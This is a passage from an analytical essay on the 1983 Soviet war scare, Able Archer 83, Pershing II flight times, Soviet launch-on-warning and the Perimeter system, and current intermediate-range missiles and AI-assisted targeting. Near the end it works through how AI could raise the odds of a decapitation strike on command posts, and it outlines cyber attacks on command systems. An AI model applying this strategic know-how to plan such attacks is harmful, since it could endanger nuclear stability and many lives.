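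But propaganda cannot explain the secret orders, since Western voters never saw the KGB's instructions or the new launch times for submarines. The activity also continued after the campaign failed. In March and April 1984, with the first missiles already in place, Soviet forces held the most comprehensive rehearsal for nuclear war that American intelligence had ever detected. That March, Reagan brought a question on an index card to a meeting with his ambassador to Moscow: did Soviet leaders really fear the United States, or was their "huffing and puffing" just propaganda? No record of the ambassador's reply has turned up. Jones thinks the answer was both, and the CIA's remark about a cover for a real fear suggests the same.

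The historian Simon Miles makes a more serious objection in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Most accounts of the war scare rely on Western sources, but Miles used the archives of former Warsaw Pact states and found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. It belonged to a KGB research institute, and the allied services were still arguing about which signs to include. The list was not final until 1986. In early October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" had yet to be taken. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

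Other documents partly support Miles. Schaefer and colleagues found that East Germany, the KGB's best source of foreign intelligence, began systematic collection only in February 1985. But Kryuchkov told Wolf in October 1983 that some KGB officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks, so collection had begun before there was a working system for interpreting the reports.

This is hard to reconcile with the American account of VRYAN, in which a working model produced monthly scores for the Politburo. There may have been two computer projects. Fischer writes that in early 1981 the KGB used a program several years old to forecast that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. The KGB could have had a program that tracked the long-run balance while it was still trying to build one that could recognise an attack. However, the evidence for VRYAN is weaker, because it comes largely from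 sources whose identities the censors removed from the American report.

Andropov's words also count against the idea that he expected an attack. In July 1981, seven weeks after his speech to the KGB, he told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He said the Americans were not building factories and palaces to destroy them, and that they wanted enough military superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without fighting.

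Miles relies heavily on this remark. The National Security Archive quotes a fuller version, which ends with "Maybe I am wrong." Even without those words, Andropov was describing a fear of vulnerability. He thought an opponent that could win a nuclear war might not need to fight one, because Moscow would have to accept its demands.

Both sides cite the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington. Miles uses them as evidence that Soviet policymakers never expected a surprise American attack. The National Security Archive cites them because Dobrynin thought Andropov was probably the one exception among the Soviet leaders he had served. Andropov had privately told Dobrynin that Reagan was unpredictable and to "expect anything from him".

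### Able Archer 83

The argument about imminent attack centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held from 7 to 11 November 1983. Headquarters staff practised requesting, approving and sending orders to use nuclear weapons. The exercise came at the end of Autumn Forge, a months-long series of manoeuvres for which the United States had flown 19,000 troops to Europe.

In the exercise's script, Soviet forces had invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, and on 4 November they crossed into West Germany, using chemical weapons. NATO replied with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When these failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out attack.

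NATO held the exercise every year, but this one had new features. Staff used a new procedure for releasing nuclear weapons and simulated moving their forces from normal readiness through every stage of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not take part.

The Advisory Board called the Soviet response unparalleled in scale. Air force units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November commanders suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. More than 36 such missions took place, far more than in earlier years.

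Viktor Yesin, who then worked on SS-20 operations at the headquarters of the Strategic Rocket Forces, recalled that his and other nuclear forces also went on combat alert and received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. He was fairly sure that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, was in the armed forces' protected command post at the exercise's climax. But Sergei Akhromeyev, Ogarkov's deputy, said there was no general alert. According to Miles, some crews at intercontinental missile bases heard that they were on alert because of the 7 November holiday, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

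The two sides also disagree about when the alert ended. Miles dates the end to 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared a real attack under cover of the exercise would have been unlikely to relax that day. The Advisory Board concluded only that the alert was over by 11 November, so it could have lasted through the most dangerous part of the exercise.

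The May 1984 estimate argued that if Moscow had feared an attack, it would have alerted much more than a few air units. The Advisory Board replied that a frightened government might prepare a few forces in secret to avoid provoking the attack it feared. That is possible, but if so, a large alert and a small one would both be evidence of fear. A better test is whether Soviet leaders acted as if they might soon be killed.

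Miles found no sign that they did. The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and mostly discussed domestic business, whereas in September it had held an emergency meeting a day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The National Security Archive objects that Andropov, who had become Soviet leader in November 1982, was seriously ill by then and made the important decisions from his hospital bed. Miles answers that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits. He also points to a false missile alarm in late September, which the General Staff immediately accepted was false.

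Soviet leaders also had good information about the exercise. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. Gelii Batenin of the General Staff recalled that Soviet listeners monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network, and that the staff expected to recognise a real order. The East German military knew the script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation.

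Much of the case for a near-war in November rests on the account of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. He said that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters sent an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, and that it implied one possible explanation was a countdown to a first strike. No copy has appeared in the archives, and KGB officers who were in Washington at the time do not remember such a telegram. Miles traces most later accounts of the crisis back to four versions of Gordievsky's story.

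The texts of Andropov's speeches, KGB annual reports and East German files have confirmed that RYaN existed and have supported much of Gordievsky's description of it. An officer from another Warsaw Pact service said that he too had been gathering information on a major NATO exercise. None of this evidence confirms the telegram or shows that anyone in the Kremlin believed it.

Soviet officers' denials also have a weakness. Several said they had never heard of Able Archer, but Jones points out that the Soviet military knew the whole series as Autumn Forge. Akhromeyev did not remember the name Able Archer, yet he called Autumn Forge and Reforger, the American airlift, the most dangerous exercises. He also said he had felt no immediate threat of war, though he had believed at the time that the United States might start one.

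Yesin said that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise but "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a real strike, and this is probably close to the truth. That doubt was a reason to put some forces on alert, but it falls well short of expecting an attack. The episode also cannot show how Moscow reacted to deployed Pershing IIs, because the missile had not yet arrived. The exercise used the older Pershing 1a, which could not reach Soviet territory.

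### Were they ready to strike first?

Soviet plans included pre-emption. Military exercises regularly had Soviet forces fire just before a large NATO nuclear strike, and officers taught that the side that launched the first mass strike would have an overwhelming advantage. In August 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met the other Warsaw Pact leaders one by one and had them sign an agreement that let Moscow order their forces to war without consulting them. The scenarios it covered included a pre-emptive Soviet attack to stop an American surprise attack. According to one report, Moscow would strike within weeks if the VRYAN score fell below 40.

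A plan does not show that leaders had decided to carry it out, though. The Advisory Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on VRYAN, or that the model was linked to military operations. The National Security Archive, which argues that the war scare was real, accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch during Able Archer. Ogarkov wrote in September 1983 that "only suicides" would gamble on a first strike, because the defender would always keep enough weapons to retaliate. He was warning Washington, but his reasoning also applied to a Soviet first strike.

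There is strong evidence that Soviet leaders had a long-term fear of vulnerability, and Pershing II made that fear worse. The evidence that they expected an attack in 1983 is weak, except possibly for Andropov. There is no evidence of a decision to strike first.

The first of these fears could still have led to war. General Valentin Varennikov recalled that in Zapad, a large Soviet exercise in 1983, his side struck first after receiving "reliable data" that the enemy's leaders had decided to attack. RYaN was supposed to provide such data. In August 1984 Wolf and Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, discussed RYaN and "the problem of not getting deceived" by false signs. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether a given development was really a crisis.

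## Did the missiles push the Soviet Union toward launch on warning?

The KGB hoped that RYaN would give Moscow days of warning. Since the late 1960s, Soviet missile officers had been working on the harder problem of how to retaliate with only minutes of warning. By the time the first Pershing II reached Germany in late 1983, they had missiles that could leave their silos in about a minute and a network that could send the launch order across the country in seconds. Soviet interest in launching early therefore predated Pershing II, but the new missile threatened to make the plan unworkable because it left so little time for anyone to decide.

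Most of the evidence comes from John Hines, a former US Army officer who interviewed retired Soviet generals, missile designers and party officials between 1989 and 1994. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) printed the interview records for the Pentagon. Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), compared them with what American analysts had believed. The interviewees were recalling events from ten or twenty years earlier, and they directly contradicted each other on some important points.

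### From firing first to firing in time

In the 1960s the Soviet Union could hardly have retaliated against a surprise attack. Andrian Danilevich, who directed the writing of the General Staff's main reference work on strategy, told Hines and colleagues that crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to attach the warhead. American missiles would have landed long before then. Danilevich said the aim was therefore "not to be late", and the military planned to strike first if war looked certain.

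In July 1969 the Defense Council, which settled Soviet military policy, met at Yalta to choose between two new missiles. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, argued that the country needed forces able to retaliate after an attack and should choose its missile accordingly. The council ordered both missiles but accepted Keldysh's strategy. Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, disliked the strategy because he remembered the German surprise attack of 1941, and he complained that the supporters of retaliation wanted to wait for a blow on the head. He had already cancelled a mobile missile in 1968 and held back the strengthening of silos.

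Newer Soviet missiles were kept fuelled and armed in their silos, and by the mid-1970s launch preparation time had fallen from 20 or 30 minutes to about one minute. Varfolomei Korobushin, who oversaw control systems at the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Hines that this was the first generation of missiles capable of a retaliatory-meeting strike. Danilevich dated the change to between 1973 and 1975.

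The Russian arms control researcher Pavel Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, traces the idea of a network that could support launch on warning to about 1972. Its first group of radars went on duty in October 1976 and the second in January 1979, when the first warning satellites were only starting to enter service. This slow build-up probably explains an inconsistency in Hines, who dates the Soviet capability to the mid-1970s but adds in a note that Moscow did not put it into practice until at least the late 1970s, because Grechko, who died in 1976, opposed it and the warning and control systems were not ready. The later date seems safer, and it still falls several years before Pershing II arrived.

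The officers wanted to fire early mainly because they doubted their command system would survive an attack. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had headed the Rocket Forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that after a full-scale American strike the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. The Rocket Forces' research institute put the figure at 10 per cent. Those estimates would mean 28 or 140 of the roughly 1,400 missiles in silos in the early 1980s. Kalashnikov complained that a single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East.

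The fear of an American first strike was also older than Pershing II. Between 1964 and 1966, Soviet engineers set off large conventional explosions near test silos and found that a nuclear blast at ground level a kilometre away could jam the door or push the silo out of the ground. Satellite photographs then showed American silos close together under fairly light covers. The General Staff concluded that the Americans did not expect to ride out an attack and must be planning to fire first. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, virtually everyone Hines interviewed had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike.

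### How many minutes were left

Korobushin gave Hines a timetable for an attack by missiles based in the United States. Satellites would detect the launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviet military would not treat the attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles towards their targets, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. An order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site in the country, and the Soviet missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready.

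If the leaders waited for radar, they had 12 minutes 47 seconds to decide (14 minutes less 1 minute 13 seconds). Korobushin thought this was more than enough, even if they took over ten minutes, but that would leave a margin of less than three minutes. The satellites gave them another 16 minutes before the radar report came in to get to a telephone and discuss what to do.

The satellites would not have warned of a Pershing II launch, because they monitored the United States for intercontinental missiles and did not cover every place from which a missile might come. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, explains that radar alone could raise the alarm. In that case, the system probably applied stricter criteria and tracked the targets for longer before it declared an attack, which would leave less time to respond.

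The CIA thought that Soviet radar would detect a Pershing II eight to ten minutes before impact. Danilevich remembered a flight time of six minutes to "vitally important regions". The table repeats Korobushin's calculation with these figures, in minutes and seconds.

| Attack | Warning before impact | Time left to decide | Margin if leaders take ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile from the United States, after radar confirmation | 14:00 | 12:47 | 2:47 to spare |
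| Pershing II, longer CIA estimate | 10:00 | 8:47 | 1:13 too late |
| Pershing II, shorter CIA estimate | 8:00 | 6:47 | 3:13 too late |
| Pershing II, Danilevich's figure | 6:00 at most | 4:47 at most | at least 5:13 too late |

In all three Pershing II cases, the warheads land before the order goes out. The real margins would have been worse, because officers would have had to check an alarm before alerting anyone. Lectures at the Soviet General Staff academy in the mid-1970s allowed three to four minutes for the warning system to inform the High Command. Under the CIA's shorter estimate, that would have left the leaders about three or four minutes.

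The Politburo of 1983 probably could not have decided anything that fast. In a 1972 exercise, officers handed Leonid Brezhnev a button that would launch missiles with dummy warheads. Danilevich, standing nearby, saw that Brezhnev was pale and his hand was shaking. Brezhnev asked Grechko several times whether this was really just an exercise. Danilevich said that in a real war "you might not find the man who will press that button".

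Danilevich said that the Soviet Union could detect a ballistic missile and predict where it would land, but had no means of detecting cruise missiles. Launch on warning cannot work against missiles that go undetected, however fast a country's own missiles and command links are.

Pershing II almost certainly could not hit Moscow from its German bases, though all of this assumes that it could. Even if it had been able to, the Americans would have needed longer-range missiles to destroy most of the Soviet silos.

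If the United States fired Pershing IIs and intercontinental missiles at the same moment, the Pershings would land about 20 minutes before the others, and Soviet satellites would already have reported the launches from the United States. For those 20 minutes, nearly all the Soviet missiles would remain undamaged in their silos. If the Americans instead delayed the Pershings so that everything landed together, the satellites would give the usual 30 minutes' notice. In both cases, the Soviet Union could retaliate as long as someone with the authority to order it was alive and could get the order to the missiles. Firing faster was therefore a poor answer to Pershing II, and it would have been better to make sure that the order could get through after Moscow was destroyed.

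### Would Moscow have fired before the first explosion?

Podvig thinks launch on warning was never the main Soviet plan. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he writes that Soviet planners considered it around 1970 and chose to ride out an attack instead. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most silos. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its own territory, so its radars would detect an attack late. Satellites could confirm an attack independently, but in Podvig's view they did not allow more time to decide.

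By his account, the Soviet procedure had two stages. After an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call with the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which connected the communication links and made a launch physically possible but did not fire anything. The leaders could order a launch only after the General Staff had confirmation of an attack, normally from detecting nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. They could also decide to do nothing, for instance if a single warhead had exploded and they thought it was an accident.

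Korobushin, by contrast, said his main objective had been a system "capable of launching as soon as launches were detected", and that the Soviet Union was preparing only for a retaliatory-meeting strike. Hines took this to mean that Soviet missiles would pass the American ones in mid-air. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* also describes the Soviet system as built on launch on warning. Podvig once thought much the same. In *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (1994), he called warning satellites vital to a launch-on-warning capability that both countries treated as a building block of deterrence.

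Part of the disagreement may be about words. Some Soviet specialists used "retaliatory-meeting strike" for a launch after the first explosions but before the remaining warheads had arrived, so two officers could both have said they planned for such a strike and meant different things. Podvig also accepts that the system could technically have launched on warning alone, though he thinks this would have been extremely risky. The fairest reading is that the Soviet Union built the ability to fire before the first explosion, but nobody knows whether its leaders would have used it. Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute, told Hines that the General Staff never really accepted riding out an attack. Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff from 1984, had little faith in quick decisions. OSD Net Assessment's *The Crowded Path to Unlimited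 Soviet Arsenals*, another version of the interview records, has him saying that a decision to pre-empt would have taken so long that Moscow could only have responded.

If Podvig is right, Pershing II disrupted Soviet plans less than the table suggests. Seven minutes is very little time to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles, but it may be enough to approve a preliminary command that does not itself launch any missiles. The danger would come later, when the explosions that confirmed the attack might also kill the people who had to order the reply.

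Podvig writes that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to move from riding out an attack towards launching while the attack was still going on. This is the best candidate for a shift in posture that Pershing II might have caused, but accurate American intercontinental missiles explain it much better. The programme behind the shift mainly involved hardening, so that a missile could take off even after a warhead had hit the silo next to it. Most of the silos were out of Pershing II's reach but within range of the intercontinental missiles.

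### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was a way to send the launch order after an attack had destroyed the normal command links. It used command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. Korobushin said their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos. A command rocket would broadcast the launch order and the authorising codes for 20 to 50 minutes as it flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could respond to the signal without any action by their crews.

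When the system was built matters to this question. Vitalii Kataev told Hines that design work on the command rockets began in the mid-1960s and that the rockets were operational by the mid- to late 1970s. Two American accounts give a later date for the completed system. KPBS (2009) gives 1984, and ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reports journalist Nicholas Thompson's finding that the Soviet Union had built it 25 years earlier. The earlier and later dates could both be right if the rockets came first and the rest of the system followed.

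Work on Perimeter probably began too early to be a response to Pershing II, even if the system entered service in 1984, only months after the missile arrived. Kataev said that systems of this kind took 10 to 15 years to develop, which would put the start between 1969 and 1974, when Pershing II was at most an experiment in guidance. The new missile may have persuaded Soviet leaders to finish the work or to spend more on it, but none of the men Hines interviewed said so. Korobushin brought up the Dead Hand in answer to a question about President Carter's directive on nuclear targeting, which he said the system would have made futile.

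It is harder to settle whether Perimeter can fire without a human. Korobushin said that sensors would detect the light, radioactivity and pressure of nuclear explosions and launch the command rockets, so that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was normally switched off and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Kataev described the system similarly and added seismic shock to the triggers.

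Surikov said he had helped design the automatic trigger and had presented it to the military leadership, but that it was never built. He said Akhromeyev rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, the same man who told Hines that it existed. Danilevich also said the Soviets had studied such triggers but stopped work on them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Hines concluded that the command rockets had very probably been deployed, while the automatic trigger had reached the design stage and possibly the prototype stage.

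According to the 2001 chapter, the designers intended that a leader who received the first signs of an attack could activate Perimeter and wait. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, the command rockets would launch automatically. Soviet officials rejected this version because the order to stop might not get through. In the version they deployed, people at a central or reserve command post have to launch the rockets. They may do so without a new order from the top only if the leader has authorised it in advance, they have lost contact with the leader, and sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory.

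Soviet documents cited by Podvig show that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the Americans that they had done so. Too few leaders supported the idea, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated that way. Documents from the time are better evidence than memories, and two of the interviews agree with them. On balance, Perimeter probably cannot fire without a human. Even in Korobushin's version, a leader makes a decision, but does so before the attack.

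Either version would have eased the problem that Pershing II posed. A leader with six minutes to judge an uncertain alarm would not have had to choose between launching at once and possibly losing the chance to retaliate. He could have authorised retaliation in advance, and if the alarm was false, there would have been no explosions and so no launch. But Perimeter could discourage a decapitation strike only if the Americans knew about it, and Podvig notes that Moscow never tried to explain its procedures to Washington.

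### What Moscow did about Pershing II

In September 1979 the Soviet government approved a plan that included a new type of radar, the Volga, to give warning of intermediate-range missiles fired from Europe. Work on the first one began in 1982 near Baranovichi in Belarus. The government approved the plan three months before NATO decided to deploy its missiles, but the alliance was already debating them, so Pershing II may well have been one of the reasons for the plan. Moscow did not finish the radar in the 1980s. That seems odd for a government that saw a six-minute attack as its most urgent danger, although other Soviet radars of the period also ran years behind schedule.

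The link is much clearer in the political reactions. Soviet negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks on 23 November 1983, and the next day Yuri Andropov announced countermeasures that he presented as a direct answer to the deployment. The Soviet Union would place more nuclear missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia and station weapons at sea to create a matching threat to the United States. Soviet missile submarines then began to patrol closer to the American coast.

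Moving submarines closer to the United States did not give Moscow more warning of an attack. The newer submarines carried missiles that could hit the United States from waters near home, where they were safer from the US Navy, so moving closer probably made them easier to find. The move gave American leaders the same short warning that Moscow was complaining about. The Soviet Union also shortened its submarines' launch times, but the first cut came three years before Pershing II, and the date of the later one is too vague to show whether the missile influenced it.

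When Hines asked whether the two American missiles had made a surprise attack possible, Danilevich said yes, and that the General Staff had been seriously worried. But the quick response he described was diplomatic. The Americans had hardly deployed a third of the missiles, he said, and "we were already compromising". The SS-20 had let Moscow hold all of Europe hostage, but Pershing II made the General Staff reconsider whether deploying the SS-20 had been wise.

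The United States eliminated its last Pershing II under the INF Treaty by mid-1991, but the Soviet concept of a "retaliatory-meeting strike", or launch on warning, outlasted the missiles. Danilevich told Hines in September 1992 that it had been the basis of Soviet thinking "until recently", and Russian doctrine still mentions launching in response to reliable data of an attack.

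## What could strike a command system within minutes today, and what does AI add?

The INF Treaty, which eliminated Pershing II and the GLCM, ended in 2019. The United States and Russia have since fielded new ground-launched missiles with the ranges it banned, and China, which never joined the treaty, has hundreds of missiles with those ranges.

The new American weapons look a lot like the Pershing II and the ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) of the 1980s. Typhon is a trailer-mounted launcher for Tomahawk cruise missiles, and the GLCM was a ground-launched Tomahawk. Typhon also fires the SM-6, a supersonic missile with a range of more than 500 km. According to *Enhancing deterrence in Europe*, by Tarociński, Menkiszak and Gibadło, a battery has four launchers with four missiles each, and the Tomahawk has a range of about 1,300 km. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has spoken of more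 than 1,600 km.

Dark Eagle uses a rocket to accelerate a glide body, which then manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge* (Rogoway, 2025) reports that Lieutenant General Frank Lozano told the US defense secretary the missile had a range of 3,500 km and could hit Moscow from London. The Pentagon had earlier given a range of at least 2,775 km. Another officer said the missile covered its range in under 20 minutes, which over 3,500 km means an average of at least 2.9 km per second.

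Dark Eagle's warhead weighs less than 30 pounds (14 kg) and scatters projectiles over an area about the size of a car park. Most of the weapon's destructive energy comes from its speed. At 3 km per second, a kilogram of material carries about as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, so even a one-tonne glide body would hit with the energy of roughly one tonne of TNT. Pershing II's warhead had a minimum yield of 5,000 tonnes. Dark Eagle could therefore wreck a radar or an antenna field, but a deep bunker would survive it.

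The army also has very few of these missiles. Each battery has up to eight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army’s Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (2026), and in late 2025 the factory was making one a month. In March 2026 Lozano said the first battery was weeks from being fully equipped, although Bloomberg Government's *Army ‘Very Close’ to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026) noted that recent Pentagon assessments had called for more testing first. By the end of November he was calling it "fully fielded", as Forces News' *Much-delayed Dark Eagle hypersonic long-range missile ready to go, says US General* reported. The army wants two more batteries by fiscal 2028, according to the Pentagon test office's *Long Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)*. Three full batteries would have 24 missiles ready to fire, compared with 108 Pershing IIs.

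Russia's Oreshnik resembles Pershing II more closely than either American weapon does. It is a ballistic missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, apparently six at a time. Russia fired one at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, without nuclear warheads, and another at the Lviv region in January 2026. Ukrainian military intelligence put its final speed at Dnipro above Mach 11. Russia has also deployed the missile in Belarus and can hit any part of Europe from there within minutes, according to 凤凰网's *惊人的反转！美国被曝因担忧俄方反应，将取消美德重要合作* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Politico's reporting.

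China's main missile of this class is the DF-26, whose crews can swap a conventional warhead for a nuclear one. The US Defense Department's 2024 report on the Chinese military put China's intermediate-range force at about 250 launchers and 500 missiles. The DF-17 has a shorter range and carries a hypersonic glide vehicle.

| Weapon | Range | Speed | Warhead | Deployment, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
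| Typhon with Tomahawk (US) | 1,300 to over 1,600 km | about 880 km/h | conventional | Philippines; Japan, with a move into storage planned for October |
| Dark Eagle (US) | at least 2,775 km, perhaps 3,500 km | above Mach 5 | conventional, very small | one battery, from a base in Washington state |
| Oreshnik (Russia) | intermediate class, up to 5,500 km | about Mach 10 | nuclear or conventional | Russia and Belarus |
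| DF-26 (China) | about 4,000 km | ballistic, several km per second | nuclear or conventional | China |
| DF-17 (China) | roughly 1,800 to 2,500 km | above Mach 5 | mainly conventional | China |

### The missiles that did not go to Germany

In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that American units with SM-6, Tomahawk and, later, hypersonic missiles would begin temporary deployments to Germany in 2026. The White House's *Joint Statement from United States and Germany on Long Range Fires Deployment* (2024) called the units "conventional" and described the deployments as a step towards permanent stationing.

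That plan is no longer going ahead. Liang (2026), in *Intermediate-Range Missile Deployment in Doubt*, blames a quarrel between President Trump and Merz, who had criticised the American and Israeli war against Iran. Politico, however, reported in June that American officials feared Russian retaliation if precision missiles went to Germany, and that the Iran war had used up too many Tomahawks. Both accounts could be true. If Politico is right, though, the risk of Russian retaliation counted against the deployment in Washington's decision.

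On 9 July Merz told parliament that Germany would instead buy Tomahawks itself and station them on German soil, and German officials said the deal included Typhon launchers, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, welcomed the news and tried to reassure Moscow, according to Tageblatt's *US-Raketen für Deutschland* (2026). Washington had promised export approval in August, but by 7 November it had published none, and internal German estimates put the first missile in 2031, according to Großwald's *European Deep Strike* (2026). So the United States has no ground-launched intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and Germany has asked to buy only the slower of the two missiles and has not yet placed an order. Britain and Germany plan a weapon with a range of more than 2,000 km "within the decade",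 but they have not named a design or a contractor.

### Flight times to capitals

The table below uses straight-line distances. Flight times for the ballistic missiles come from the same rough formula that gave ten minutes for a Pershing II flying 1,800 km. Those for Dark Eagle are based on its stated average speed.

| Missile and route | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Pershing II, German bases to Moscow (beyond its nominal range) | 2,030 km | 11 minutes |
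| Oreshnik, Minsk area to Paris | 1,830 km | 10 minutes |
| Oreshnik, Minsk area to London | 1,870 km | 10 minutes |
| DF-26, Lhasa to New Delhi (hypothetical launch site) | 1,350 km | 9 minutes |
| Dark Eagle, Wiesbaden to Moscow (cancelled deployment) | 2,050 km | 12 minutes |
| Tomahawk, Kanoya in Japan to Beijing | 1,600 km | 1 hour 50 minutes |

A missile on a high arc takes longer. Ukrainian intelligence put the flight time of the Dnipro strike at 15 minutes, though the distance was only about 800 km.

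Distance limits what several of these weapons can reach, as it did for Pershing II. Kanoya, the Japanese air base that hosted Typhon in 2026, is about 1,600 km from Beijing, at the edge of the Tomahawk's published range. Kadena on Okinawa, where the Americans planned to store the system from October, is more than 1,800 km from Beijing. Dark Eagle could hit mainland China from Guam, as Lozano also said, but it could not reach Beijing, which is about 4,000 km from the island. In Europe the border has moved east, so German Tomahawks could be stationed closer to Moscow than any Pershing II was. Berlin is about 1,600 km from Moscow.

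Britain and France are therefore the nuclear-armed governments most exposed in December 2026 to a ground-launched missile with Pershing II's flight time. Both keep missile submarines at sea, and British captains carry sealed orders in case London is destroyed, so Oreshnik could kill a government's leaders without preventing retaliation. Washington is out of range of every missile in the table. Moscow and Beijing face the same danger from submarine-launched missiles as they have for decades, but no American Dark Eagle is based within range of either city.

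### What AI does between detection and firing

Targeting means finding an object, identifying it, following it, choosing a weapon, getting approval and firing. For most of the 20th century, the slow part was examining images by eye. AI software now searches satellite and drone images for shapes that resemble tanks or launchers, compares them with radar returns and intercepted radio signals, and lists likely targets with their coordinates. It can also suggest which unit should fire. An officer then accepts or rejects each target.

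The best-documented American system is Maven, which began as a Pentagon project to analyse drone video. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study for Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven in exercises could match the output of a targeting cell that needed some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in 2024 that AI had helped identify targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on one day that February. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), she quoted an officer who could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it.

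Maven was faster than soldiers but less accurate. By Manson's figures, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, so those rates are probably out of date. The Israeli case raises a different worry, that people may barely check a system's output. Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in the magazine +972 that a system called Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. He wrote that officers often spent only 20 seconds on each name, though they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database.

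None of these operations involved nuclear weapons, but they show that armies already let software narrow down their targets, and that the human check can become very quick.

Faster targeting matters most when the target can move. Suppose a mobile command post drives off at 40 km/h just after a satellite photographs it. The next table compares the size of the area it could be in when the missile arrives if staff take an hour to process the image and if software cuts that to five minutes. The processing times are invented.

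| Processing time | Missile flight time | Distance moved | Area to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 12 minutes (Dark Eagle) | 48 km | 7,200 km² |
| 5 minutes | 12 minutes (Dark Eagle) | 11 km | 400 km² |
| 60 minutes | 110 minutes (Tomahawk) | 113 km | 40,000 km² |
| 5 minutes | 110 minutes (Tomahawk) | 77 km | 18,500 km² |

The same software shrinks the area where the vehicle could be 18-fold for the fast missile but only about twofold for the Tomahawk, because most of the Tomahawk's delay is flight time. Newer Tomahawks can receive new coordinates in flight, which helps if something is still tracking the target. Even 400 km² is far too large for a warhead that covers an area the size of a car park, so the attacker needs to track the vehicle until impact. Continuous tracking is also the central difficulty in hunting mobile missile launchers.

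A bunker poses none of these problems for an attacker, because planners can measure its position years ahead, as they did for Pershing II. Saving 55 minutes of analysis therefore gains them nothing. AI might still help them work out which bunkers are in use by looking for patterns in traffic, heat and radio signals around each one, much as KGB officers once counted cars at the White House.

That could greatly improve the odds of a decapitation strike. In the earlier example, where each missile had an 80 per cent chance of working, 100 missiles spread over 50 command posts had a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. If AI could rule out 30 of the posts, the attacker could fire five missiles at each of the other 20 and have a better than 99 per cent chance of destroying those. But suppose there is a 2 per cent chance, for each post ruled out, that somebody there can order retaliation.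 That would be a very good error rate for picking targets in Syria, but the chance that all 30 posts are harmless is only 0.98³⁰, or 55 per cent, which lowers the whole attack's chance of success to 54 per cent.

### Attack by software

An intruder in a command post's computers might only need to delay an order, forge a message or blank a radar screen for a quarter of an hour, whereas a missile has to destroy the post. The intruder has to get into a connected machine, move to the systems that matter, and remain undetected until exactly the right moment to act.

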